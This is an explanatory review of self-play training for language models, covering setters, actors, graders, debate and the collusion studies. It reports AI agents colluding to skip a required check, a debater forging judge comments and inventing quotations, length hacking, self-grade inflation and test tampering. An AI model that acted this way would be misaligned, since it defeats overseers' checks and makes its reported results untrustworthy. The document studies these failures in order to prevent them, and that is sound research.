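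To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The first also had 507 invalid questions, and the second had versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired while trying to keep the topic and difficulty the same. The two trained models did about equally well at first. By the end, the one trained on repaired questions averaged 49.9 in mathematics and the other 46.5, barely above the base model's 46.2. A much stronger model wrote the repairs, so some of the difference may come from generally better questions. Even so, the result is good evidence that the invalid questions contributed to the decline.

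R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. By the fifth round, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of a sample. R-Zero penalises repetition by grouping questions with similar wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward. But the setter could generate the same calculation in different words, and the software split the most common type into 22 groups. If a type makes up 30% of a batch, for example, the penalty should be 0.30, but splitting the type evenly into 22 groups reduces it to about 0.014.

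### Teaching the actor to reject questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, lets the actor answer "INVALID". Before self-play begins, the actor trains on 1,943 questions from earlier R-Zero rounds, which GPT-5.6 Sol labelled valid or invalid. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 for other mistakes. The penalty discourages it from rejecting every question that looks difficult.

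During self-play, the actor first checks each new question nine times. If more than half of the checks reject it, the setter's reward is:

setter's reward = ½ − share of checks that reject the question

Seven rejections out of nine would give −0.28. If the question passes, the actor answers it ten times, and the setter earns the share of answers that match the majority or the share that don't, whichever is smaller. But the setter earns nothing if a frozen copy of the base model finds that the question repeats any of eight others drawn at random from the batch. If 10% of the batch is one type of exercise, a question of that type has about a 43% chance of passing this check (0.9⁸). At 30%, the chance is about 6%.

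R-Zero's score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, below the untrained model's 46.2. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in the tenth round. Its score collapsed late in training without the validity check, but removing the repetition check caused only a mild decline, and the score stayed above the untrained model's.

The answer keys also differed greatly in accuracy. Li and colleagues counted how often the majority answer was right in the tenth round, excluding invalid questions. R-Zero's majority answers were right 2% of the time, so the actor was training on an almost entirely wrong answer key. R-Quest's were right 55% of the time, which is still a poor key given how well the model's scores were holding up.

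GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels that taught the actor what counts as valid, and it also judged the questions afterwards. The estimate that at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid from the fourth round onwards may therefore be slightly too high. The benchmark scores don't have this problem. But R-Quest isn't a closed loop, because the labels came from a stronger model and the labelled questions make up 10% of the actor's training data in every round.

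The human-derived questions that Yu and colleagues mixed into self-play helped in a similar way. The setter saw up to five of them as examples before writing a question, and the actor trained on them alongside the self-made ones. Even 1% of the dataset, or about 2,300 questions, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average 1.4 points above R-Zero's. R-Quest starts with a similar number of questions.

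### A gate that runs the program

When the task is a program, software can check its validity without a model. *Survive or Collapse* uses this to separate the selection of training tasks from the way the loop rewards the two roles, although selection and rewards usually change together.

One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes short Python programs with inputs and then predicts what they print. A data gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and prints the same thing both times. With the gate off, the software admits any task it can read.

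The actor earns its reward by matching either the true output or its own other answers, as in the example with 16 attempts. The setter earns 1 minus the actor's solve rate, which is measured against either the true output or the setter's stated output for the program.

The researchers ran seven of the eight possible combinations, first in Python and then in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns a single whole number. These are the resulting accuracies:

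| Gate | Setter's reward based on | Actor's reward based on | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Setter's claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
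| Off | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| | *Before training* | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The model learned under every combination when the gate was on, and rewarding agreement lowered the Python score by only 0.04. With the gate off, every Python run fell below 0.01, even when both roles' rewards depended on the true output.

The tiny language helps to show why, because the ungated runs failed in two ways. When rewarded for agreement, the actor learned to give matching answers regardless of what the program did. Within about 200 steps in Python, it earned nearly the full reward while getting almost everything wrong. Accuracy fell in the tiny language too, so Python's quirks can't be the only cause.

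When its reward depended on the true output, the actor collapsed only in Python. In Python, the setter drifted towards programs with no single correct output, such as ones that depend on the random ordering of some collections, so an answer key taken from one run was partly arbitrary. Programs like this can't be written in the tiny language, where the actor stayed close to its starting accuracy.

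In the ungated Python runs that rewarded the actor for agreement, the model collapsed sooner when the setter's reward used the true output than when it used the setter's own claim. The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the better-informed setter writing cleaner programs, on which the actor can more easily settle on one answer, right or wrong. The setter's reward wouldn't discourage this, since it rises as the actor's accuracy falls.

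The paradox concerns the speed of collapse, and both Python runs ended near zero. In the tiny language, the run with the better-informed setter finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The experiments therefore show that giving the setter better information can't make up for an actor whose reward ignores correctness, but they don't show that it is generally harmful.

### Letting a few bad tasks through

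A real filter will make some mistakes, so the researchers also tested a leaky gate, which admitted every valid program and a fixed percentage of the invalid ones. The setter's reward depended on its own claims, and the actor's reward depended on agreement.

When no invalid programs were admitted, accuracy on predicting Python outputs was 0.674. Admitting 5% of invalid programs barely changed this, but the gap between the actor's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on predicting outputs was still 0.651 when 20% of invalid programs were admitted, but fell to 0.004 when 40% were.

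A broader set of tests was slower to reveal the problem. With the 40% leak, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average across several kinds of task was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average fell below that only with a 70% leak, so a developer who watched only the average could easily have missed the collapse. The gap on the training tasks gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the true outputs, which a loop without an answer key doesn't have.

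To test whether a small leak would be safe once the model had learned the basics, the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then let in 5% of invalid programs. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that kept the strict gate. Puzzlingly, the same leak had done almost no harm when it was there from the start. Chance differences between runs may partly explain this, but none of the leaks improved the results.

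The strict gate prevented collapse but didn't keep the model improving. Learning was fast for about 160 steps, slowed while the model mostly reused old tasks, and stalled after about 440 steps. By then, less than 1% of the setter's output was entering the training pool. Progress was limited mainly by the setter, which rarely wrote new tasks of suitable difficulty, so a looser gate would not have helped.

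### The gate as an outside check

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward it tested, even one with no access to correct answers. The gate is an outside check, because Python decides whether a task is valid regardless of how much the model's answers agree. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can safely train on its own agreement alone. In the gated run where both rewards came from the model, the actor was never given the true outputs, but every new task it trained on had one.

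R-Zero has no comparable check. Its filter measures how often the actor's answers agree with each other, and that same agreement determines which answers count as correct and what the reward is. A code interpreter can't run a word problem twice to check that it has a single answer, so R-Quest has to use a trained model, and its starting labels came from outside the loop.

Valid questions alone may not prevent collapse. Majority voting on existing collections of questions, almost all of them presumably valid, also ended in collapse, though in some runs only after about 1,000 steps. The gated runs used small batches of tasks and lasted at most 700 steps. The gate clearly removed one cause of collapse, but in a longer run the actor might still have converged on wrong answers to valid questions.

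## Collusion between workers and checkers

A colluding checker skips the required check because approval earns both it and the worker a reward, whereas a judge with a blind spot misses errors unintentionally. Language models readily collude in a game that rewards it, and training them on the evidence behind each verdict almost stops this. Developers can also remove the reason to collude by giving the worker and checker opposite rewards, so that no arrangement benefits both, but each then has a reason to fool whoever decides the winner.

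### Telling collusion from a shared mistake

A checker that can't see an error will pass it, so lenient grading alone doesn't prove collusion. The case is stronger if both agents are rewarded for approval, if the checker skips a check it was told to make, and if its leniency depends on its partner or their shared history. A checker with a blind spot would make the same mistake on its first task, with an unfamiliar partner and no reward. Dependence on history isn't enough by itself, because self-attribution bias also depends on the conversation and occurs without a reward.

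*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) defines collusion by its payoffs, as coordination within a group that makes its members better off and the other players worse off. This definition suits the games the paper studies, where collusion harms other players. When one agent checks another, collusion usually harms whoever relies on the check.

Some people worry that copies of one model, asked to check each other, might deliberately cover for each other to pursue a shared aim. Zeng and Rudzicz tested the narrower question of whether models would accept a secret advantage in a game. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, even though they were told the advantage was unfair to the other players. The other two always refused when told this, but often accepted when the wording left it out.

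### A checking game with an impossible rule

The best measurements of collusion between checkers come from a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in 2026. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe it and report its results. Two agents play ten episodes, and each episode goes like this:

1. Each agent solves its own task with software tools, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug. The software logs every tool call.
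2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule says that the verdict must rest on the other agent's complete log.
4. Both agents see their reward and find out whether each verdict was right. Each then writes a private note, which stays in its memory for later episodes.

Five messages hold about 1,000 characters, and a log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the rule allows only rejection. But both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, even if the verdict breaks the rule.

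No pair colluded in the first episode. In one run, an agent followed the rule and rejected its partner's work, but the feedback marked the verdict wrong because the work was correct. This happened again, and by the fourth episode the agent had written itself a note: "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It then accepted, and the feedback marked that verdict right. Its partner had also learned not to reject work automatically when the log was missing.

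Across ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. Being good at the tasks didn't prevent this. On the ten task sequences Luo and colleagues used for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%), yet both of its agents accepted each other's work without the log in 82% of episodes. The lowest rate was 14%, for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

The models' weights don't change during the game, so all this learning happens in the agents' memory. The private notes seem to matter a lot. When a Qwen3.6 agent that had been rejecting wrote a note relaxing the rule, it accepted in the next episode 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes.

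### Why a penalty is a poor fix

The untrained Qwen model that Luo and colleagues studied solved about 87% of its tasks. An agent that can't see the log therefore expects the following from its own verdict:

accept: 10 × 0.87 = 8.7 points

reject: 10 × 0.13 = 1.3 points

One might try to train the agents out of this by adding a penalty for accepting bad work. Let p be the chance that the partner's work is right. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, where λ is the extra penalty. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is right and +1 if it is wrong. The averages are:

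accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting pays more only when:

λ > (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48 ÷ 0.13, or about 11. A penalty of 10 would therefore be too small, because accepting blindly would average −0.56 and rejecting −0.74. If the agents were right 95% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 36, and at 99% it would have to exceed 196. Better agents produce less bad work, so the penalty applies less often, and following the rule means rejecting good work more often. A very large penalty also makes training erratic, because a few rare events dominate the reward.

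### Paying for evidence

Luo and colleagues' remedy is to base the training reward on whether the evidence arrived:

| What the checker received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the verdict is right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log, and the verdict is wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

When the log is missing, rejecting now earns more than accepting, however good the partner is. A correct verdict based on the log earns more than either, so the agents still have a reason to send and read logs. A simple text comparison determines whether the log arrived, without relying on a model's judgment.

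Qwen3.6 27B was trained on 192 runs of six episodes each. In some of these, the agents could send the full log. The agents still saw the original points and feedback during play, and only the training signal changed. On the test sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training.

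The method also rewards each agent for solving its own tasks. The worker and the checker share weights, so training only the checker's behaviour can disrupt the worker's. Without the task reward, the agents solved 80.8% of their tasks after a third of the training, compared with 86.7% with it, and they colluded more.

The trained agents accepted 92% of the time when the complete log arrived, the same as before training, so they hadn't simply learned to reject everything. They also didn't depend on having a well-behaved partner. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

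### What keeps the collusion going

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a version of the same game with two rounds of messages to find out what sustains collusion once it has started. He saved 15 runs for each of three models just after both agents had accepted without the log for the second time. He then resumed each run with one thing changed. This table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

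| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never colluded, so the collusion doesn't come from an inability to apply the rule. The same models apply it correctly until a history of rewards leads them to stop, and they apply it again once that history is gone.

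The zeros for replacing one agent are a little misleading. The pair never both accepted because the newcomer always rejected, but the agent that kept its memory still accepted without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. When the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one agent was replaced, and in 2 of 15 runs when both were.

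The agents' learned behaviour looks more like a habit than loyalty to a partner. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". Colluding agents answered truthfully all 60 times, although they had accepted most of the work in the same episodes. They also accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of wrong work when the partner had admitted that it might be wrong. The behaviour therefore meets the tests of mutual benefit, a skipped check and dependence on history, but it depends much less on who the partner is.

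#### How artificial the game is

The rule in this game can't be satisfied, and following it means rejecting work that is usually fine. Accepting a convincing summary is arguably sensible, and Cahyono calls it a reasonable adaptation. When he told colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, and then planted 135 pieces of faulty work, they accepted only 2. Making the check feasible, where a developer can, is probably a better first step than penalties or retraining.

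Agents also skip checks they could make. When messages were long enough to carry the log, Luo and colleagues' untrained agents still accepted without receiving all of it in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35% if formatting differences are ignored. Training reduced these figures to 33% and 21%. These results all come from one environment, and the training enforces a rule specific to it. Such training would be harder to apply where someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

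### Paying the two sides to disagree

In the checking game, both agents gain when both accept good work. If instead one agent's gain is the other's loss, they cannot both gain by colluding.

Several self-play systems discourage collusion between the task setter and the actor by rewarding the setter when the actor fails. In *J-Zero*, the setter's reward starts from 1 minus the judge's average score for the actor's answers, with further terms for validity and variety. This stops the setter from giving the actor easy tasks that make both look good. But it also encourages impossible and contrived tasks, as rewards for difficulty tend to do. When an LLM judge does the scoring, the setter can presumably also raise its reward by asking questions on which the judge underrates good answers.

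*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programs and their tests. It argues that if one model writes both and can see the program, it may write trivial tests, because the reward for passing code makes up for the loss on weak tests. The paper calls this self-collusion. Earlier self-play systems avoided it by hiding the program from the test writer, but then the tests couldn't target the program's specific bugs. Code-A1 trains separate models for the two tasks and lets the test writer read the code.

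The program's reward is the share of tests it passes. In the simplest case, the test writer's reward is:

test writer's reward = ½ × share of valid tests + ½ × share of tests the program fails

If all five tests are valid and the program passes two, the program earns 0.4 and the test writer 0.8. If the program passes all five, the test writer earns only 0.5.

The obvious way to cheat is to write a test with a wrong expected answer, which a correct program would fail. To prevent this, the software runs each test on a known correct solution and replaces any wrong expected value. This makes the arrangement much safer, but it requires a correct solution to every training problem. Models trained this way wrote programs at least as good as those from models trained on human-written tests. The experiments don't show how common self-collusion is, because the self-play model that Wang and colleagues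 used for comparison never saw the code it was testing.

#### Prover–verifier games

A prover–verifier game trains the checker against deliberate deception. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that it accepts. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

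The main benefit is that the verifier is trained on persuasive mistakes before an actor can exploit them. As training went on, people working under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Training the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct, so the method still needs an answer key.

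Making a solution easy to check can also make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses two models to avoid this. One solves the problem and stays fixed, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. In its experiments, the solutions became easier to check without losing accuracy.

#### Debate

In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018, hoping that a weak judge could follow an argument between experts even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report success.

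The most encouraging result so far comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model uses the same weights for both roles, solving the problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the two roles can't both gain by going easy on each other, even though they share weights.

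Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. It began inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge or from a critic. This happened in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked a little higher and then stayed there:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
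| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The 2-point gain is small and comes from only three runs without the critic and four with it. The lack of a decline is more useful, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Much of the gaming moved to the critic, however. With no length limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with long critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of between 50 and 150 words, but they think that debate training without some such restriction leads to hacking the judge by default. A short limit also makes subtle errors harder to explain.

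Even with the limit, by late in training Bob had learned to admit only rarely that Alice was right. The standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher if the judge rejected them. Sometimes it quibbled over the wording of the problem instead. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply helped this weaker judge considerably, although both sides also used capital letters and bold text.

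A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less for itself once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. With only five pairs tested, the rule is plausible but not established, though a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

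More elaborate forms of debate may be harder to train. In prover–estimator debate, a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then pursues the claim where it judges the estimator to be most mistaken. In theory, this stops a dishonest prover from hiding an error in a part of the argument that is too hard to check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about long passages. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates stopped being informative. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what is rewarded in theory and what models can learn through gradient-based training. This may be the cause, but a model this small could also have struggled with the passages themselves.

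## Separate weights, frozen copies and access to the grader

Opposed rewards remove a reason to collude, but they don't correct a mistake that both roles share or stop an actor from tampering with its test. Developers can also give each role its own weights, freeze the grader while the actor trains, or limit what the actor can read and change. The first two don't help if the actor can edit the test. Separate weights have done better than shared weights in the few direct comparisons, although two copies of one model still share most of their knowledge. Freezing a grader stops it from drifting, but the actor can still find its biases.

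### One model or two

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, once with separate copies as task setter and actor and once with a single model in both roles:

| Round | Maths score, two copies | Maths score, one model | Correct answer keys, two copies | Correct answer keys, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.2% | 46.6% |
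| 3 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The two copies peaked 1.8 points higher than the single model, and separate weights delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The single model's majority votes were wrong more often in every round. Huang and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence about questions it had written itself. However, each version voted on its own questions, so the single model may just have written harder or less sensible ones.

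The difference was much larger in *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains small models to use software tools. The task setter writes a user's request, a list of available tools, and the correct call, such as a flight search with the right dates and cabin class. The actor sees the request and the list and must produce the call. With separate copies for the two roles, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8. With shared weights it reached only 30.4, a gain about a quarter as large.

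*Tool-R0* attributes the lower final score to interference between the two roles' updates. The task setter has to explore a wide range of requests, while the actor has to be exact, so an update that helps one may undo what the other has learned. This explanation is plausible, but the lower score doesn't show that interference caused it.

Sharing weights can also help. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses one set of weights to write optimisation problems in words and to turn them into code for commercial optimisation software, which serves as an outside check. Training the model only as the actor also made it better at writing correct problems, a benefit that a separate task setter would not have received. Training both roles gave an average score of 81.6, compared with 75.1 for training only the actor, but this difference isn't evidence for sharing because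 a separately trained task setter might have supplied equally good problems.

SPADE also uses a single model, and at 30 billion parameters its average on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Liu and colleagues needed several adjustments to keep the training stable. They calculate advantages separately for each role, so that each role's rewards are compared only with its own. They give the task setter's updates extra weight, because it writes far fewer environments than the actor makes attempts. They also delay the task setter's update until the actor has finished training on those environments, since the task setter's reward depends on how often the actor succeeds over that whole period. The shared weights have changed by then, so the algorithm has to correct for this.

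Separate weights may help mainly when the models supply the answer key. They did better than shared weights in R-Zero, Tool-R0 and the earlier Dual-Play experiments, and in all three the models supplied the key. Absolute Zero and the optimisation system share weights successfully, and both use a program to check answers. A mistake that both roles make does more damage when it can end up in the key. But these systems also differ in their tasks and model sizes, so settling the question would require comparing shared and separate weights under an outside check.

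#### What two copies still have in common

Two copies of a base model learned from the same text and start with the same gaps in their knowledge. Self-play then changes them only a little. When R-Zero peaked in round three, the task setter had received only 15 updates and the actor 45. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied Absolute Zero and found that the updates change relatively few of the weights and that the model's reasoning ability stays within the base model's limits.

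Using separate copies of a model can stop the two roles' updates from interfering with each other, and it may reduce overconfidence. But it is unlikely to remove a blind spot that the copies share. A judge from another model family has a better chance of catching that.

### A frozen grader

A grader that shares weights with the actor changes whenever the actor trains. The simplest fix is to grade with a frozen copy of the starting model, as *SCOPE* does. The frozen copy reads a source document, writes at least three yes-or-no criteria, and scores each answer by the share of criteria it meets.

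Three rounds of this raised Qwen3 8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks from 37.7 to 43.1. Training it instead on about 9,000 curated prompts with the same frozen grader raised the average to 41.5. Two other models gained 10.4 and 7.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini scored most of these benchmark answers, so the gains don't depend on the frozen copy's own scores.

The frozen copy has a weakness for long answers, however, and training can exploit it. SCOPE therefore multiplies the rubric score by a length factor. The factor is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and 0.05 for answers of 2,048 tokens or more. In between, it follows part of a cosine curve:

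length factor = 0.05 + 0.475 × (1 + cos(π × (length − 1,024) ÷ 1,024))

An answer that meets 80% of the criteria scores 0.80 at 1,000 tokens, 0.42 at 1,536, and 0.04 at 2,048. Even an answer that meets every criterion scores only 0.525 at 1,536 tokens, so padding an answer to meet one more criterion rarely raises its score.

Without this penalty, Qwen3 8B did about as well for two rounds, then fell to 32.8 in the third, well below its score before any training. It had begun to cut its private reasoning short to leave room for a longer visible answer. The actor had learned to exploit the grader's bias toward longer answers, though the grader was no more lenient than at the start. A length penalty addresses only this known bias, and the grader may have others.

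#### Where the frozen copy's ability matters

The grader in SCOPE writes the criteria and checks answers against them. The researchers varied the size of the model for each job separately, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, during one round of training. Changing the model that checked answers moved the average score by only 0.7 points. Using the 4-billion-parameter model to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using the 32-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.5. The smallest model often left facts specific to the document out of its criteria, so almost any answer on the right topic met them.

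This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the grader's access to the source document. Without the document, a frozen copy would have to rely on the knowledge the actor started with.

A fixed grader might also limit how far the actor can improve. Over six rounds, SCOPE's gains shrank from 2.0 points per round to 0.4, bringing the average to 44.8. The actor may have been approaching the grader's limit, but gains from reinforcement learning usually slow down anyway. A much larger rubric writer helped only a little, which is some evidence against a hard limit, at least early in training.

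### A grader that learns

Letting the grader train might raise the limit, but it needs something to learn from. Its own verdicts won't do, as the meta-judge of 2024 showed. *J-Zero* instead trains its judge on pairs of answers whose order the researchers think they know from how the answers were made. There are two kinds:

- **Role pairs.** The actor and the task setter both answer the same task. The actor's answer counts as better, because the actor has trained to answer tasks and the task setter has trained only to write them.
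- **Subtask pairs.** The task setter splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the actor solves each, and the task setter combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the actor's answer to the whole task in one go.

Suppose the task is to plan a family's week in Paris. In a role pair, the actor's plan should beat the task setter's. In a subtask pair, a plan assembled from separate work on transport, hotels and activities should beat one the actor wrote straight through.

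The judge is a reward model, which gives each answer a number instead of a written verdict. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the judge scores the answer assumed to be better 2 and the other 1, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so the correction is stronger. This is useful when the assumed order is right, but when it is wrong, training pushes hardest against the judge's correct judgments.

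#### What the learning judge added

Averaged over two Qwen models, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than R-Zero on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. It was still improving after ten rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model, whereas R-Zero peaked after two in the same tests. These results for that model show how much the judge's training contributed:

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
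|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero, subtask pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, both kinds of pair | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, J-Zero already had about two-thirds of its lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks and almost half on open-ended ones, so a good part of the improvement comes from having this judge at all. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained outside the loop on a large collection of preferences. The phrase "from Zero Data" in J-Zero's title is therefore true of the tasks but not of the standard by which the judge scores the answers.

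Training the judge helped, especially on open-ended tasks. The version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, which *J-Zero* attributes to the actor reaching the limit of what the judge could distinguish. But on open-ended tasks, the frozen version scored 19.6 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and only 16.4 with an 8-billion-parameter one. If the judge's ability set the limit, the smaller judge should presumably have led to a lower score.

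The method also helped a Llama model much less. There, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 1.1 points on checkable tasks and 0.3 on open-ended ones.

#### Are the pairs in the right order?

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in each pair in both orders, and they dropped ties. The actor's answer won 87.9% of the role pairs in the first round and about 66% later. The combined answer won 21.1% of the subtask pairs in the first round. It won fewer than half in each of the first three rounds, more than half from the fourth round on, and about 70% to 80% later.

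Splitting up a task doesn't help an actor that can't yet solve the parts, so the early subtask pairs were mostly in the wrong order. The judge trained on equal numbers of subtask pairs and role pairs, so only about 55% of its first-round pairs were in the right order, close to the 50% expected by chance. This weakens *J-Zero*'s argument that the judge always had a usable signal because the role pairs were reliable early and the subtask pairs later. Leaving out the subtask pairs until the fourth round would be an obvious improvement to try.

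A less visible problem with the role pairs is that they can reinforce the judge's errors. Their order isn't supposed to depend on the judge's scores, but the actor learned to answer by earning high scores from that same judge. If it has learned a trick that raises those scores, its answers will contain the trick and the task setter's may not. The role pair then trains the judge to treat the trick as a sign of quality. This could partly explain the falling win rate, although the researchers attribute the fall to harder tasks on which both roles do badly. Subtask pairs may partly counteract the problem, since they reject the actor's ordinary answer.

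Tests outside the loop suggest that the judge's improvement was real. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain came from pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, on which accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. SCOPE's frozen grader, by contrast, favoured longer answers, and nothing in the loop could correct it.

A learning grader is therefore worth having when fresh evidence keeps it accurate. DeepSeekMath-V2 used experts' ratings as that evidence, and Kimi K2 used problems with checkable answers. J-Zero's pairs are much easier to produce, but they have to be checked to make sure they are in the right order, which in this case required a stronger model.

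### When the actor can reach the grader

All these comparisons assume that the grader sees the actor's real work and runs the intended test. Suppose a coding agent works in a folder that also contains the unit tests. If the agent changes every test to pass automatically, a frozen grader, a grader from another company and an ordinary script will all report success. An actor can also include messages to the grader in its answer, like the fake comments from the judge in the debate experiments.

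The most direct form of access is letting the actor report its own score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested this on three tasks with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of doing the task. When the models' grades for themselves set their rewards, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. When the models still graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward, most of the inflation disappeared, though some overconfidence remained.

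That remedy may not be enough for a more capable model. The paper warns that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developer releases it.

#### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) describes a training method for cases where the actor can't be completely kept away from the grader. The agent learns from a supervisor's approval of its actions. Ordinarily, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. Training applies the feedback only to the action the agent asked about.

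A small invented example shows why this helps. The agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating system, which deserves 0. Once it has tampered, every rating comes out as 10:

| What the agent did | Rating if asked about working | Rating if asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 1 | 0 |
| Tampered | 10 | 10 |

With ordinary approval, the agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose that feedback is decoupled and that the agent tampers half the time. The average ratings are:

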